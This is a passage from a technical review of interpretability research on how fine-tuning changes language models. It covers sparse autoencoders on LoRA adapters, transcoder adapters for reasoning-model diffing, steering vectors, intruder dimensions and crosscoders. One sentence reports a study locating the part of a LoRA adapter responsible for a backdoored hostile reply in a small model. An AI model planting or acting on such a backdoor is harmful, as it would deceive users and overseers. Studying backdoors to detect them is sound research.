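A component may seem to respond to several things because each feature involves a combination of components, like the neurons in the invented example with French, code and poetry. Ward and colleagues looked for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder. It took as input all 448 values at one token, from every layer and both kinds of block. It had 3,584 features, eight times the number of inputs, and used an average of 16 on each token. About 2,000 features remained after they removed those that were never active.

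Under the same labelling procedure, 62% of these features were cleanly monosemantic and another 22% were broad but consistent. Of the original components, 22% were cleanly monosemantic. The examples, again cherry-picked, include features for "Hmm" expressing hesitation, "is" meaning equality in a definition, the formula for the volume of a sphere, and the word "closed" in topology.

The improvement is consistent with information being spread across components, but two other properties of a sparse autoencoder could also make labels clearer, even if no feature combined two components. Its features are zero on most tokens, whereas components are nonzero on nearly all of them. It can also use separate features for a component's positive and negative ends. A simple control would be to split each component into its positive and negative ends, set weak values to zero, and label the 896 results.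 If many more than 22% were monosemantic, combining components would explain less of the improvement.

With so many features, each one can also be very narrow, which makes it easier to describe. In a set of 1,000 problems, a feature for the volume of a sphere may depend on only a few texts. A feature can also predate fine-tuning. Qwen could probably already recognise the formula, and the adapter may be responding to an existing direction.

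There is causal evidence that ordinary LoRA spreads out what it learns. Masiak and colleagues looked for the part of an adapter that was both necessary and sufficient for their hostile reply. In gemma-2-2b with adapters in every layer, that part contained a median of 41.2% of the row-and-column pairs in ordinary LoRA, compared with 3.4% in TopKLoRA at the same rank. Some of this spread may come from the arbitrary mixing of pairs within a rank-64 adapter, which can't happen at rank 1. The experiment also tested one backdoor in a small model, so it supports the general idea more than it supports any particular feature from Ward's autoencoder.

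*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained only on the base model failed to reconstruct what adapters contributed. An audit that relied on those autoencoders could therefore miss changes made by fine-tuning, which is a practical reason to train a separate autoencoder on the adapter.

### Which parts of the adapter does the model need?

Ward and colleagues also set parts of the adapter to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Removing the adapters in layers 44, 45, 46 or 62 had the greatest effect. MLP adapters mattered more than attention adapters, and those on gate projections had the largest average effect.

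KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, whether it affects a step in the argument or a comma, so we can't conclude that layers 44 to 46 contain most of the new reasoning ability. The researchers measured benchmark scores only after removing all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters. Each test also shows what the remaining adapters can do alone.

| Benchmark | Base model | Whole adapter | MLP adapters only | Attention adapters only |
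|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% (7) | 50.0% (15) | 36.7% (11) | 13.3% (4) |
| MATH500 | 83.4% (417) | 91.0% (455) | 90.0% (450) | 84.4% (422) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% (97) | 58.1% (115) | 51.5% (102) | 50.5% (100) |

On MATH500, the MLP adapters alone kept 87% of the gain and the attention adapters alone kept 13%. The MLP adapters also did better on AIME, where the attention adapters alone left the model worse than before training. On GPQA-Diamond, the MLP adapters alone kept 28% of the gain and the attention adapters alone kept 17%, a difference of only two questions. More than half of the gain on that benchmark therefore depended on having both.

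The MLP adapters therefore matter more in mathematics, but the science result gives little reason to favor either the MLP or the attention adapters. The attention adapters' low scores also don't show how well they would do if trained alone, because Ward and colleagues trained both sets together. The attention adapters may have learned to prepare information for the MLP adapters, which were missing in the test.

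A similar experiment on a fully fine-tuned model gave a clearer answer. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with those of its base model and kept all its other weights, including attention. The resulting model showed little sign of reasoning. Its answers were only slightly longer than the base model's, and its accuracy was moderately higher on some mathematics benchmarks. MLP changes are therefore important in full fine-tuning as well as in rank-1 adapters, although this experiment also combined parts that had not been trained together.

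### Does the gain depend on what the directions detect?

In Ward and colleagues' inconclusive steering tests, the directions had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, when the model tended to write "Wait". The directions could be causing the model to reconsider, but a model trained to check its work might also write "Wait" when any large disturbance makes its own text look wrong. Adding random directions of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

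If the adapter works through many small changes, pushing on one of 448 components would do little, which would help explain the weak effect at normal strength. What the components detect may also matter less than what they write.

Some very small adapters do not respond to the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes training one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and adding it to the residual stream at every token. In the notation for a rank-1 adapter, this replaces α(a·x)b with b alone. On mathematics, these vectors matched the accuracy of models fully trained by reinforcement learning, while adding about 0.0016% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model.

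In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one of these vectors for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. The logit lens showed that the vector was most closely aligned with the token "To", and it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with that word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

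A large benchmark gain can thus have a very simple cause. The effect of the vector in the second-to-last layer was more complicated. Sinii and colleagues found that it kept over half its gain in Qwen when they added it after the final attention block, so only the final MLP layer and the output matrix could process it. Besides "To", it made words for the process of solving a problem more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution".

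Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and contain only its strongest directions, two in the main experiments. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. This kind of adapter can't learn to detect a new direction because it can only read and write along W's strongest directions.

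Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which then scored 91% on GSM8K. Their paper gives the starting score as both 76% and 88.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Six mathematics benchmarks provide better evidence. The average score across them rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

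These results apply less directly to Ward's adapter, which learned from examples of R1's reasoning. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters on worked solutions instead of rewards, the model scored only 83% on GSM8K. Imitating another model's traces requires learning a lot about how that model writes, and useful detectors may matter more for that. The starting model also matters, because Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to perform as well.

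Even when a rank-1 adapter does learn detectors, they may differ from those that full fine-tuning learns. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters by reinforcement learning and compared them with the strongest direction in each matrix's update from full training. If a and b are the adapter's input and output directions and v and u are those from full training, all of length 1, the similarity of the two updates is

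(a·v)(b·u)

The similarity between the adapter's update and the full fine-tuning update was close to zero across the layers. Their output directions agreed better than their input directions, so the two updates differed most in what they responded to. A list of what an adapter responds to is therefore weak evidence about what a fully fine-tuned model has learned to recognise.

Ward and colleagues have published their adapter's weights, so others could test how much its detectors matter. For example, they could replace each of the 448 values with its average over the training text, keeping each component's strength constant across tokens, and then rerun the benchmarks. If most of the gain survived, the labels would describe when the components are active without explaining why the model reasons better.

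## Can a sparse dictionary make an MLP update readable?

A sparse dictionary can describe an MLP update as a few features per token, each with something that activates it and a direction it adds. The most detailed attempt is the transcoder adapter study by Hu and colleagues (not the Hu who introduced LoRA). Their features reproduce most of what fine-tuning did to the MLP layers of a reasoning model. Many of the features are easy to label, but the labels don't explain much about why the model reasons better.

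The model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples from R1. This was full fine-tuning, not LoRA.

### How a transcoder adapter works

A transcoder is a sparse network that approximates an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because sparse autoencoders don't explain the layer's computation. An autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons. To trace how a feature before the MLP layer affects a feature after it, a researcher has to go through all those neurons, and the answer holds only for the text examined.

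A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder:

f = ReLU(Ex + c), T(x) = Df + d

But x is now the input to the MLP layer, and training compares T(x) with the layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets how hard. Feature i detects the direction eᵢ, a row of E, and writes the direction dᵢ, a column of D. Its direct contribution to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

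fᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ)

Only fᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds for every text.

Transcoder features seem about as readable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Transcoders may also be more accurate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that its MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions were closer to those vectors than the autoencoder's, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. This is a favourable case, because ordinary MLP layers aren't built this way.

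A transcoder adapter leaves the base model's MLP layer in place and learns only the difference:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

One feature of T is much like a rank-1 adapter around the whole MLP layer, with a threshold added. Hu and colleagues trained 8,192 such features for each of the model's 28 layers. They took all the other weights from the reasoning model, so each layer of their replacement model computes

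h′ = h + Attention_tuned(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

Training changes only T. One part of the loss is the KL divergence between the replacement model's next-token probabilities and the reasoning model's. Another compares their residual streams after each layer ℓ:

Σ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖²

where ĥ_ℓ comes from the replacement model and h_ℓ from the reasoning model. Even a small difference here can matter if later layers are sensitive to it. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran one model up to a randomly chosen layer, passed its residual stream to the remaining layers of the other, and penalised any divergence from the reasoning model's predictions. They did this in both directions. Without this "bridging loss", the residual streams still matched closely, but predictions were much worse when the researchers combined layers from the two models.

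The last part of the loss is the sparsity penalty,

λ Σ ‖dᵢ‖fᵢ

summed over all features in all layers. The length of dᵢ is included because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making fᵢ smaller and dᵢ longer. Five values of λ gave five adapters, with between 0.1 and 10 features active per token in an average layer. The training text was 50,000 reasoning traces from another model, QwQ-32B, and 71% of it was mathematics.

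### Does the model need its MLP changes?

A transcoder adapter can't explain changes to attention or embeddings, so Hu and colleagues needed to check that the MLP changes mattered. They did this with the hybrid model mentioned earlier, which has the base model's MLP layers and showed little sign of reasoning. They also measured how often a model's most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's (top-1 error), using 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model.

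| Model | Non-MLP weights | MLP layers | Top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base | Base | 39.2 |
| Hybrid | Reasoning | Base | 28.5 |
| Sparsest adapter | Reasoning | Base plus adapter | 13.6 |
| Densest adapter | Reasoning | Base plus adapter | 9.2 |
| Retrained MLPs | Reasoning | Base, then trained to match the reasoning model | 8.5 |

The changes outside the MLP layers lowered the error by almost 11 points on their own. The last row is an estimate of the best result possible with this training text. The adapters closed between three quarters and nearly all of the gap between the hybrid and that estimate.

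Top-1 error can hide important failures, because many tokens are easy to predict and every model predicts each token from the reasoning model's preceding text. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, a base model and a reasoning model disagreed markedly on about 8% of output tokens. A 9% error rate could in principle include most of the tokens that matter.

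Benchmarks are a better test because the model has to write the whole answer itself. With the adapters, answers were about as long as the reasoning model's, from roughly 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME 2025. The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning. The model with retrained MLPs fell short by a similar amount, so much of the missing accuracy is probably due to the training text, which came from a different model and contained no trace longer than 10,000 tokens.

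The hybrid's failure is harder to interpret. It fell into repetitive text in 31.6% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model, which suggests that the combined parts don't work well together. Hu and colleagues tried putting worked examples in the prompt, which roughly halved average accuracy, and retraining the weights that normalise the residual stream, which raised accuracy only from 29.4% to 29.9%. So the failure isn't due to a lack of examples or a mismatch that simple rescaling would fix, but the parts could still be mismatched in a more complicated way.

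Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, concluded instead that reasoning depends mainly on attention's O matrix. They moved parts of a reasoning model into its base model. The table gives their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the two models Hu and colleagues compared, with scores converted to problems solved.

| Weights from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 problems solved (of 30) | Average tokens per answer |
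|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| O | 6 | 5,418 |
| Q, K and V | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0 | 15,532 |
| All | 7 | 11,892 |

Moving only the O matrices brought the base model within one problem of the reasoning model, although this was an improvement of only four problems. With the reasoning model's MLP layers, the base model wrote repetitive nonsense.

At 7 billion parameters, moving O made answers longer but didn't notably improve accuracy, which agrees with the hybrid test, which also moved O. Moving the MLP layers still made the model much worse, so neither the attention changes nor the MLP changes work well alone at this size. The hybrid test is good evidence that the model needs its MLP changes, but we can't conclude that the ability to reason is located there.

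Shao and Wu also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, training only the O matrices, the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation weights. The model matched full fine-tuning on AIME 2024 (36.7%) and came close on MATH500 (89.0% against 90.6%). On GPQA-Diamond it gained only 3.5 points, compared with 10.6 for full fine-tuning. Like other placement experiments, this one doesn't show that full fine-tuning works mainly through O.

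### What do the features respond to?

Hu and colleagues used an average of 1.4 active features per token in each layer to interpret the adapter, or about 39 across the model. They compare this with 20 to 200 per layer for dictionaries that reconstruct everything, a range they take from *SAEBench* (2025), which trained autoencoders with targets of 20 to 640 active features. The comparison is rough because those autoencoders reconstruct activations instead of imitating MLP layers.

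Even so, the difference between two MLP layers seems much easier to describe than a whole layer, partly because there is less to describe. Without an adapter, the hybrid already agrees with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with sparse features, and the result matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts. That figure isn't directly comparable with Hu's, because the test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. But the replacement also had a harder task, because it had to reproduce everything the MLP layers do. With a transcoder adapter, the base MLP layers still do most of that computation, and they remain unexplained.

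To measure readability, Hu and colleagues had one language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most. A second model call then used the description to pick out the five activating texts from a set of ten, where the other five were random. Accuracy was 82 to 84% for adapter features and 80% for ordinary neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. When the activating texts were a random sample instead of the strongest examples, accuracy for adapter features fell to 69 to 73%, so the descriptions fit strong activations better than typical ones. The study didn't run the random-sample test on neurons, so we can't tell whether adapter features or neurons would do better on typical text.

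A language model also sorted 7,000 of the adapter's features by their strongest examples and the tokens they promote:

- About 48% were general language features, for example for punctuation or common words.
- About 37% were for technical content in mathematics, science or code.
- Only 8.6% related directly to the habits of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or rechecking a step.

The remaining 6% or so had no clear pattern. Under the same procedure, about 3% of MLP neurons were related to reasoning in both the base and reasoning models, so the adapter captures these habits more than neurons do.

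Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more by increasing technical knowledge than by adding mechanisms for reasoning. The counts are weak evidence for this because nearly all the training text was technical, and the adapter only had to reproduce changes that appear in such text. The counts also treat every feature equally, regardless of how often it is active or whether it affects the answer. Some of the general language features may just adjust the MLP layers to the changed attention layers, which would fit the hybrid's tendency to repeat itself when those adjustments are missing.

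The published results include little about differences between layers, but they do include eight random examples of each type of reasoning feature. The examples that mainly promote words such as "Wait" all come from layers 16 to 21, counting from zero, while those that respond to a stage in the reasoning, such as finding a contradiction, all come from layers 3 to 14. Part of this pattern probably comes from the method, since Liu and Deng found that the tokens a feature promotes are rarely meaningful in earlier layers.

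A sparse dictionary can show what activates a feature in a middle-layer update and still leave the feature's effect unclear. For example, one feature in layer 11 is active at the end of questions such as "is that all?" and "is that the final answer?", but the tokens it promotes most, which include "GitHub" and "Exceptions", don't explain what it does.

### Which features produce "Wait"?

Hu and colleagues examined one behaviour in detail. On an AIME 2025 problem, the replacement model correctly worked out after about 1,100 tokens that the answer was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The researchers traced this prediction back using the same kind of calculation that Arora and colleagues used to find important neurons.

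The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features depended on very few other adapter features, mainly ones active only on the formatting at the start of the conversation, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest of their input came from the text through the base model. Earlier hesitation words in the answer also made "Wait" more likely.

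The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the token "70" and no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. Traces from other points where the model wrote "Wait" looked similar. The model may write "Wait" without having detected anything wrong. But these traces hold attention weights fixed, so they would miss a check that worked by changing which tokens the model attends to.

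They then searched the whole adapter for both kinds of feature. They counted a feature as a hesitation feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, and found 4,812. They found another 811 whose strongest examples were nearly always at the same place in the formatting. Together these make up 2.4% of the adapter's features. The table shows how often the model wrote "wait" with and without these features.

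| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid, no adapter | Nearly 0 |
| Hybrid plus formatting features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both | 8.2 |

As expected, removing features chosen for promoting "wait" makes the word rarer. The last three rows show that the two groups have a far larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The formatting features are active at the same positions whatever the question, so they may act as a nearly constant signal that attention carries to later tokens. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had less effect than adding or removing these 5,623.

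Without either group, answers were less than half as long on every benchmark, but accuracy did not fall on MATH500, AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition) or GPQA-Diamond. On AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%, which is 18 fewer correct answers in 300 attempts at 30 problems. Much of the text in the model's answers therefore seems to add little accuracy, except perhaps on the hardest problems.

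The result also held in the original reasoning model. Hu and colleagues subtracted the same features' outputs from it at half strength, because full strength made the text incoherent. Answers became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than it had in the replacement model.

These features are the method's clearest success. But most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning remains without them, so it must come mainly from the other 97.6% of features or from changes outside the MLP layers. Most of those other features have labels such as punctuation or algebra, which don't explain how the features help the model solve problems.

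### Does the dictionary show the real mechanism?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. In the earlier three-neuron example, a single gate adapter changed the output in very different directions on texts A and B. A transcoder could learn one feature that is active on A and writes the first change, and another that is active on B and writes the second. Both features would be accurate and easy to label, but nobody could tell from them that a single gate direction caused both changes. On a third text, both features might be inactive while the real adapter still changed the output.

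Olah (2025) found in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that training can produce this kind of error. A transcoder learned to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input, although the network processed it like any other. The sparsity penalty encourages this because using one special feature incurs a smaller penalty than using several general ones. Olah presents the work as preliminary.

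Hu's adapter learned its formatting features under similar conditions, since the same markers open every training text and the loss rewards sparsity. These features could be a shortcut, even if they write the correct vectors. Hu and colleagues suppressed them in the original reasoning model only together with the hesitation features, so suppressing them alone would be a useful check.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a broader reason to doubt transcoders. In 13 published transcoders, they found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers, these copies often accounted for about half of all feature activity. The other features were less consistent across training runs. The researchers trained two transcoders with about a million features each, differing only in their random starting weights. Only 22,000 features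 appeared in both, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer responded to small changes in the input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. At their strongest activations, neurons were also about as readable as transcoder features. Transcoders did much better on specific word pairs. For 75.6% of the pairs, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right pair, while this was true of the best-matching neuron for almost none.

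These results concern transcoders that imitate whole layers. Transcoder adapters may do better, because their loss includes the effect on later layers and on predictions. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another problem, where features that can write to many layers at once reduce a chain of several steps to one. Hu's features write only to their own layer, so they can't skip steps this way.

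Finding copies of neurons in a transcoder adapter would be helpful, because it would suggest that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened particular neurons. Training the adapter twice from different random weights would also show which features are stable enough to interpret.

### Could this work for LoRA?

The method doesn't require full fine-tuning, so the tuned MLP layer could be a base layer with LoRA adapters. If those adapters were only on MLP matrices, the attention and embedding weights would be unchanged, and the hybrid would be the base model. The dictionary could then cover the whole update, which it can't do for the reasoning model.

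Other researchers have built dictionaries for the complete MLP layers of both the base and fine-tuned models. *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* does this for Gemma 2 2B and a version fine-tuned for medicine. These dictionaries also describe what the base model does, but someone then has to match features between them. Researchers can also compare models with crosscoders or with autoencoders trained on activation differences.

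A transcoder adapter would probably be most useful for LoRA on gate and up projections, where even a rank-1 update can write in a different direction on each text. It would help less with a rank-1 adapter on a down projection, which already writes along one known direction, though it could separate the different contexts that activate the adapter. However, researchers would have to study thousands of features per layer instead of one pair of vectors.

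LoRA would also allow a check that full fine-tuning doesn't. If a layer's only adapter is rank-1 and on the gate or up projection, it changes nothing on tokens where a·x is zero, so a transcoder that imitates it accurately should add almost nothing on those tokens. If the transcoder's features are active there and their outputs don't cancel, it is adding a change that the adapter didn't make.

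## Does fine-tuning add new features or reuse old ones?

Most of the direct evidence points to reuse. Fine-tuned models often rely on features and components the base model already had, and training changes when the model uses them and what effects they have. Several studies report new structure after fine-tuning, but their measures can also count a reused feature as new, or give similar results for random directions.

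If fine-tuning mostly reuses features, the directions that matter in the tuned model should also exist in the base model, and the same components should account for most of the performance in both. An ability that seems to have disappeared should come back after very little training. If fine-tuning creates features, the tuned model should contain directions unlike any in the base model, and the old components should not be able to produce the improvement alone.

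Both views can be right about the same adapter. Suppose a rank-1 adapter's *a* detects a request for French, which the base model already represents, and its *b* is an existing direction that raises the scores of French words. The adapter then adds a new connection between two old features. The studies below differ partly because some looked at directions, some at components and some at connections.

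### The case for reuse

Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). They compiled some from a program and trained others on artificial grammars. In one experiment, they took a model that could count one symbol and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could answer those examples correctly by adding a constant to the old count.

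The models often learned small additions of this kind, which the researchers call wrappers. Pruning a few weights or neurons could remove a wrapper and restore the old ability. A simple classifier could still recover the old answers from the activations, and a few steps of further training revived abilities that seemed lost. But the new tasks were close to what the models could already do, which made a wrapper an easy solution. A task unlike anything the model can already do might require more than a wrapper.

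Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave LLaMA-7B sentences about the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and asked it what one box contained. They found 72 attention heads that could do this task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average and leaving the MLP layers in place.

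| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model (%) | Same 72 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads scored 0 to 1%. The paper reports that the old heads recover 89% of the LoRA model's accuracy (73% compared with 82%), but this overstates the case for reuse, because the untuned model's 66% is already 80% of the LoRA model's accuracy. The old heads account for 7 of the 16 points that the LoRA model gained.

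When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore kept the old mechanism and added to it. Copying activations from the tuned circuits into LLaMA-7B improved its answers, so the models' representations had also stayed compatible.

A striking example of reuse comes from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for an activation direction that causes backtracking, when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They had the reasoning model write solutions and used GPT-4o to mark where the solutions backtracked. To get the direction, they ran the *base* model on the same text, averaged its activations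 8 to 13 tokens before each of these points, and subtracted its overall average activation.

Adding the resulting direction to layer 10 of the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. The same calculation on the reasoning model's own activations gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the first. According to the logit lens, the base model's direction does not directly promote "wait". It seems to represent something more abstract, which the reasoning model has learned to respond to by backtracking.

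The direction had a clearly larger effect than several others tested, including random noise. But noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, which supports the earlier worry that any large disturbance can have this effect in a reasoning model. The direction is active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is probably one of several causes. The study covers only one model, which DeepSeek had fully fine-tuned.

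*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues for a broader change. It describes a model's reasoning as a sequence of switches between hidden states, inferred from the model's activations. Reasoning models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had more distinct switching patterns than their base models. This doesn't conflict with reuse of individual features, because a model can switch between existing states in a new order. Transplanting the reasoning dynamics into base models improved their answers to hard problems, so the base models could already make some use of those dynamics.

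### Do the connections change more than the components?

LLaMA-7B was already fairly good at the box task. By contrast, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematics problem that their models initially did badly on, including arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples. They trained Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and looked for the circuit behind its answers at successive points in training. A circuit's nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections between them. The researchers scored each edge by its estimated effect on the output and kept the top 5%.

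As a proportion of their number in the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes from one checkpoint to the next. Most of the added or removed edges were in the middle layers, while new nodes were mainly in the middle and later layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes the connections between existing components.

Edges change more than nodes partly because of how changes are counted. A node with ten edges stays in the circuit if nine of them are replaced, so the edges can change by 90% while the nodes stay the same. An edge with a score near the cutoff can also drop out and return several times, and each time counts as a change. To find out how much of the rewiring is due to training, one would need to know how much the edges differ when the circuit is estimated twice in the same unchanged model, using different samples of problems.

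The edge changes seem to contain useful information. When the researchers gave a higher LoRA rank to the layers whose edges changed most, accuracy averaged 2.46% better than with standard LoRA of a similar size. New connections among old components would also explain why the circuits in the box task grew without losing their original heads.

### Are intruder dimensions new features?

The best-known evidence for new structure comes from the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after training. Let x₁, x₂, … be the output-side singular vectors of the original matrix, and let y be one of the strongest singular vectors of the tuned matrix, usually among the top ten. They call y an intruder dimension if

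max over i of |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where ε is a threshold such as 0.5. An intruder is therefore a strong direction in the tuned matrix that does not closely match any single singular vector of the original.

LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa, a smaller model, on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics at rank 2,048, where the update is no longer very low-rank.

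Intruders are closely linked to forgetting, which here means a higher prediction loss on text like the original training data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and training lengths, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. The same change to a rank-16 adapter removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%, so some intruders matter for the task. Weakening an original singular vector of similar strength made forgetting worse.

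This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting, but they can't be the only cause, because full fine-tuning usually led to more forgetting than LoRA in the same study despite having almost no intruders. LoRA led to more forgetting than full fine-tuning when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and LoRA added more intruders with each task.

An intruder isn't necessarily a new feature, because singular vectors are not features. Even when the original singular vectors span a whole 4,096-dimensional space, a direction in that space can have a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them. A feature that the base model already has may well be a mixture of many singular vectors like this. If an adapter wrote strongly along it, the matrix would gain an intruder even though the feature was old. *VeFA* (2025) instead defines intruders as vectors outside the span of the original ones,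 but a square matrix of full rank can't have any.

A random direction can produce an intruder too. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong it has to be. For a square matrix with p singular values σ₁ to σ_p, the threshold is

θ = p / Σᵢ [ z / (z² − σᵢ²) ]

where z is slightly larger than the largest singular value. An intruder should appear when the largest singular value of (α/r)BA exceeds θ. The formula assumes that the update points in a random direction, so it depends only on the original weights and says nothing about what the adapter learned.

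They tested the formula on 18 adapters by gradually scaling each one up and recording when intruders appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of the matrices. This is only limited support for the formula, because the choice of z alone typically moves θ by a factor of more than two, and giving every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold did just as well. The formula was more useful for telling which matrices would have intruders at normal strength. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

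The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread each update over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA puts its whole update into at most r directions.

Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates of equal size. A single strong random direction created an intruder in every matrix they tested, while one aligned with the strongest original singular vectors never did. These updates involved no training, so an update's strength and direction are enough to create an intruder.

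Real adapters can also learn a task without many intruders. In a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, 91% of the matrices had them. When Xie and Alanwar retrained it with half the learning rate, that figure fell to 27% and forgetting fell by about three quarters, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Intruders can be a sign of forgetting, but they are weak evidence that the model has learned to represent something new.

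### Can a crosscoder identify a new feature?

Activations are a more natural place to look for features than singular vectors. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and gives each feature a single activation fⱼ but two directions, pⱼ for the base model and qⱼ for the tuned one:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼpⱼ + constant
ĥ_tuned = Σ fⱼqⱼ + constant

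If pⱼ is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction and appears to exist only in the tuned model. Researchers found many such features in early crosscoders and suspected that fine-tuning had created them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training method can produce them by mistake. The original crosscoder has the penalty

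Σ fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

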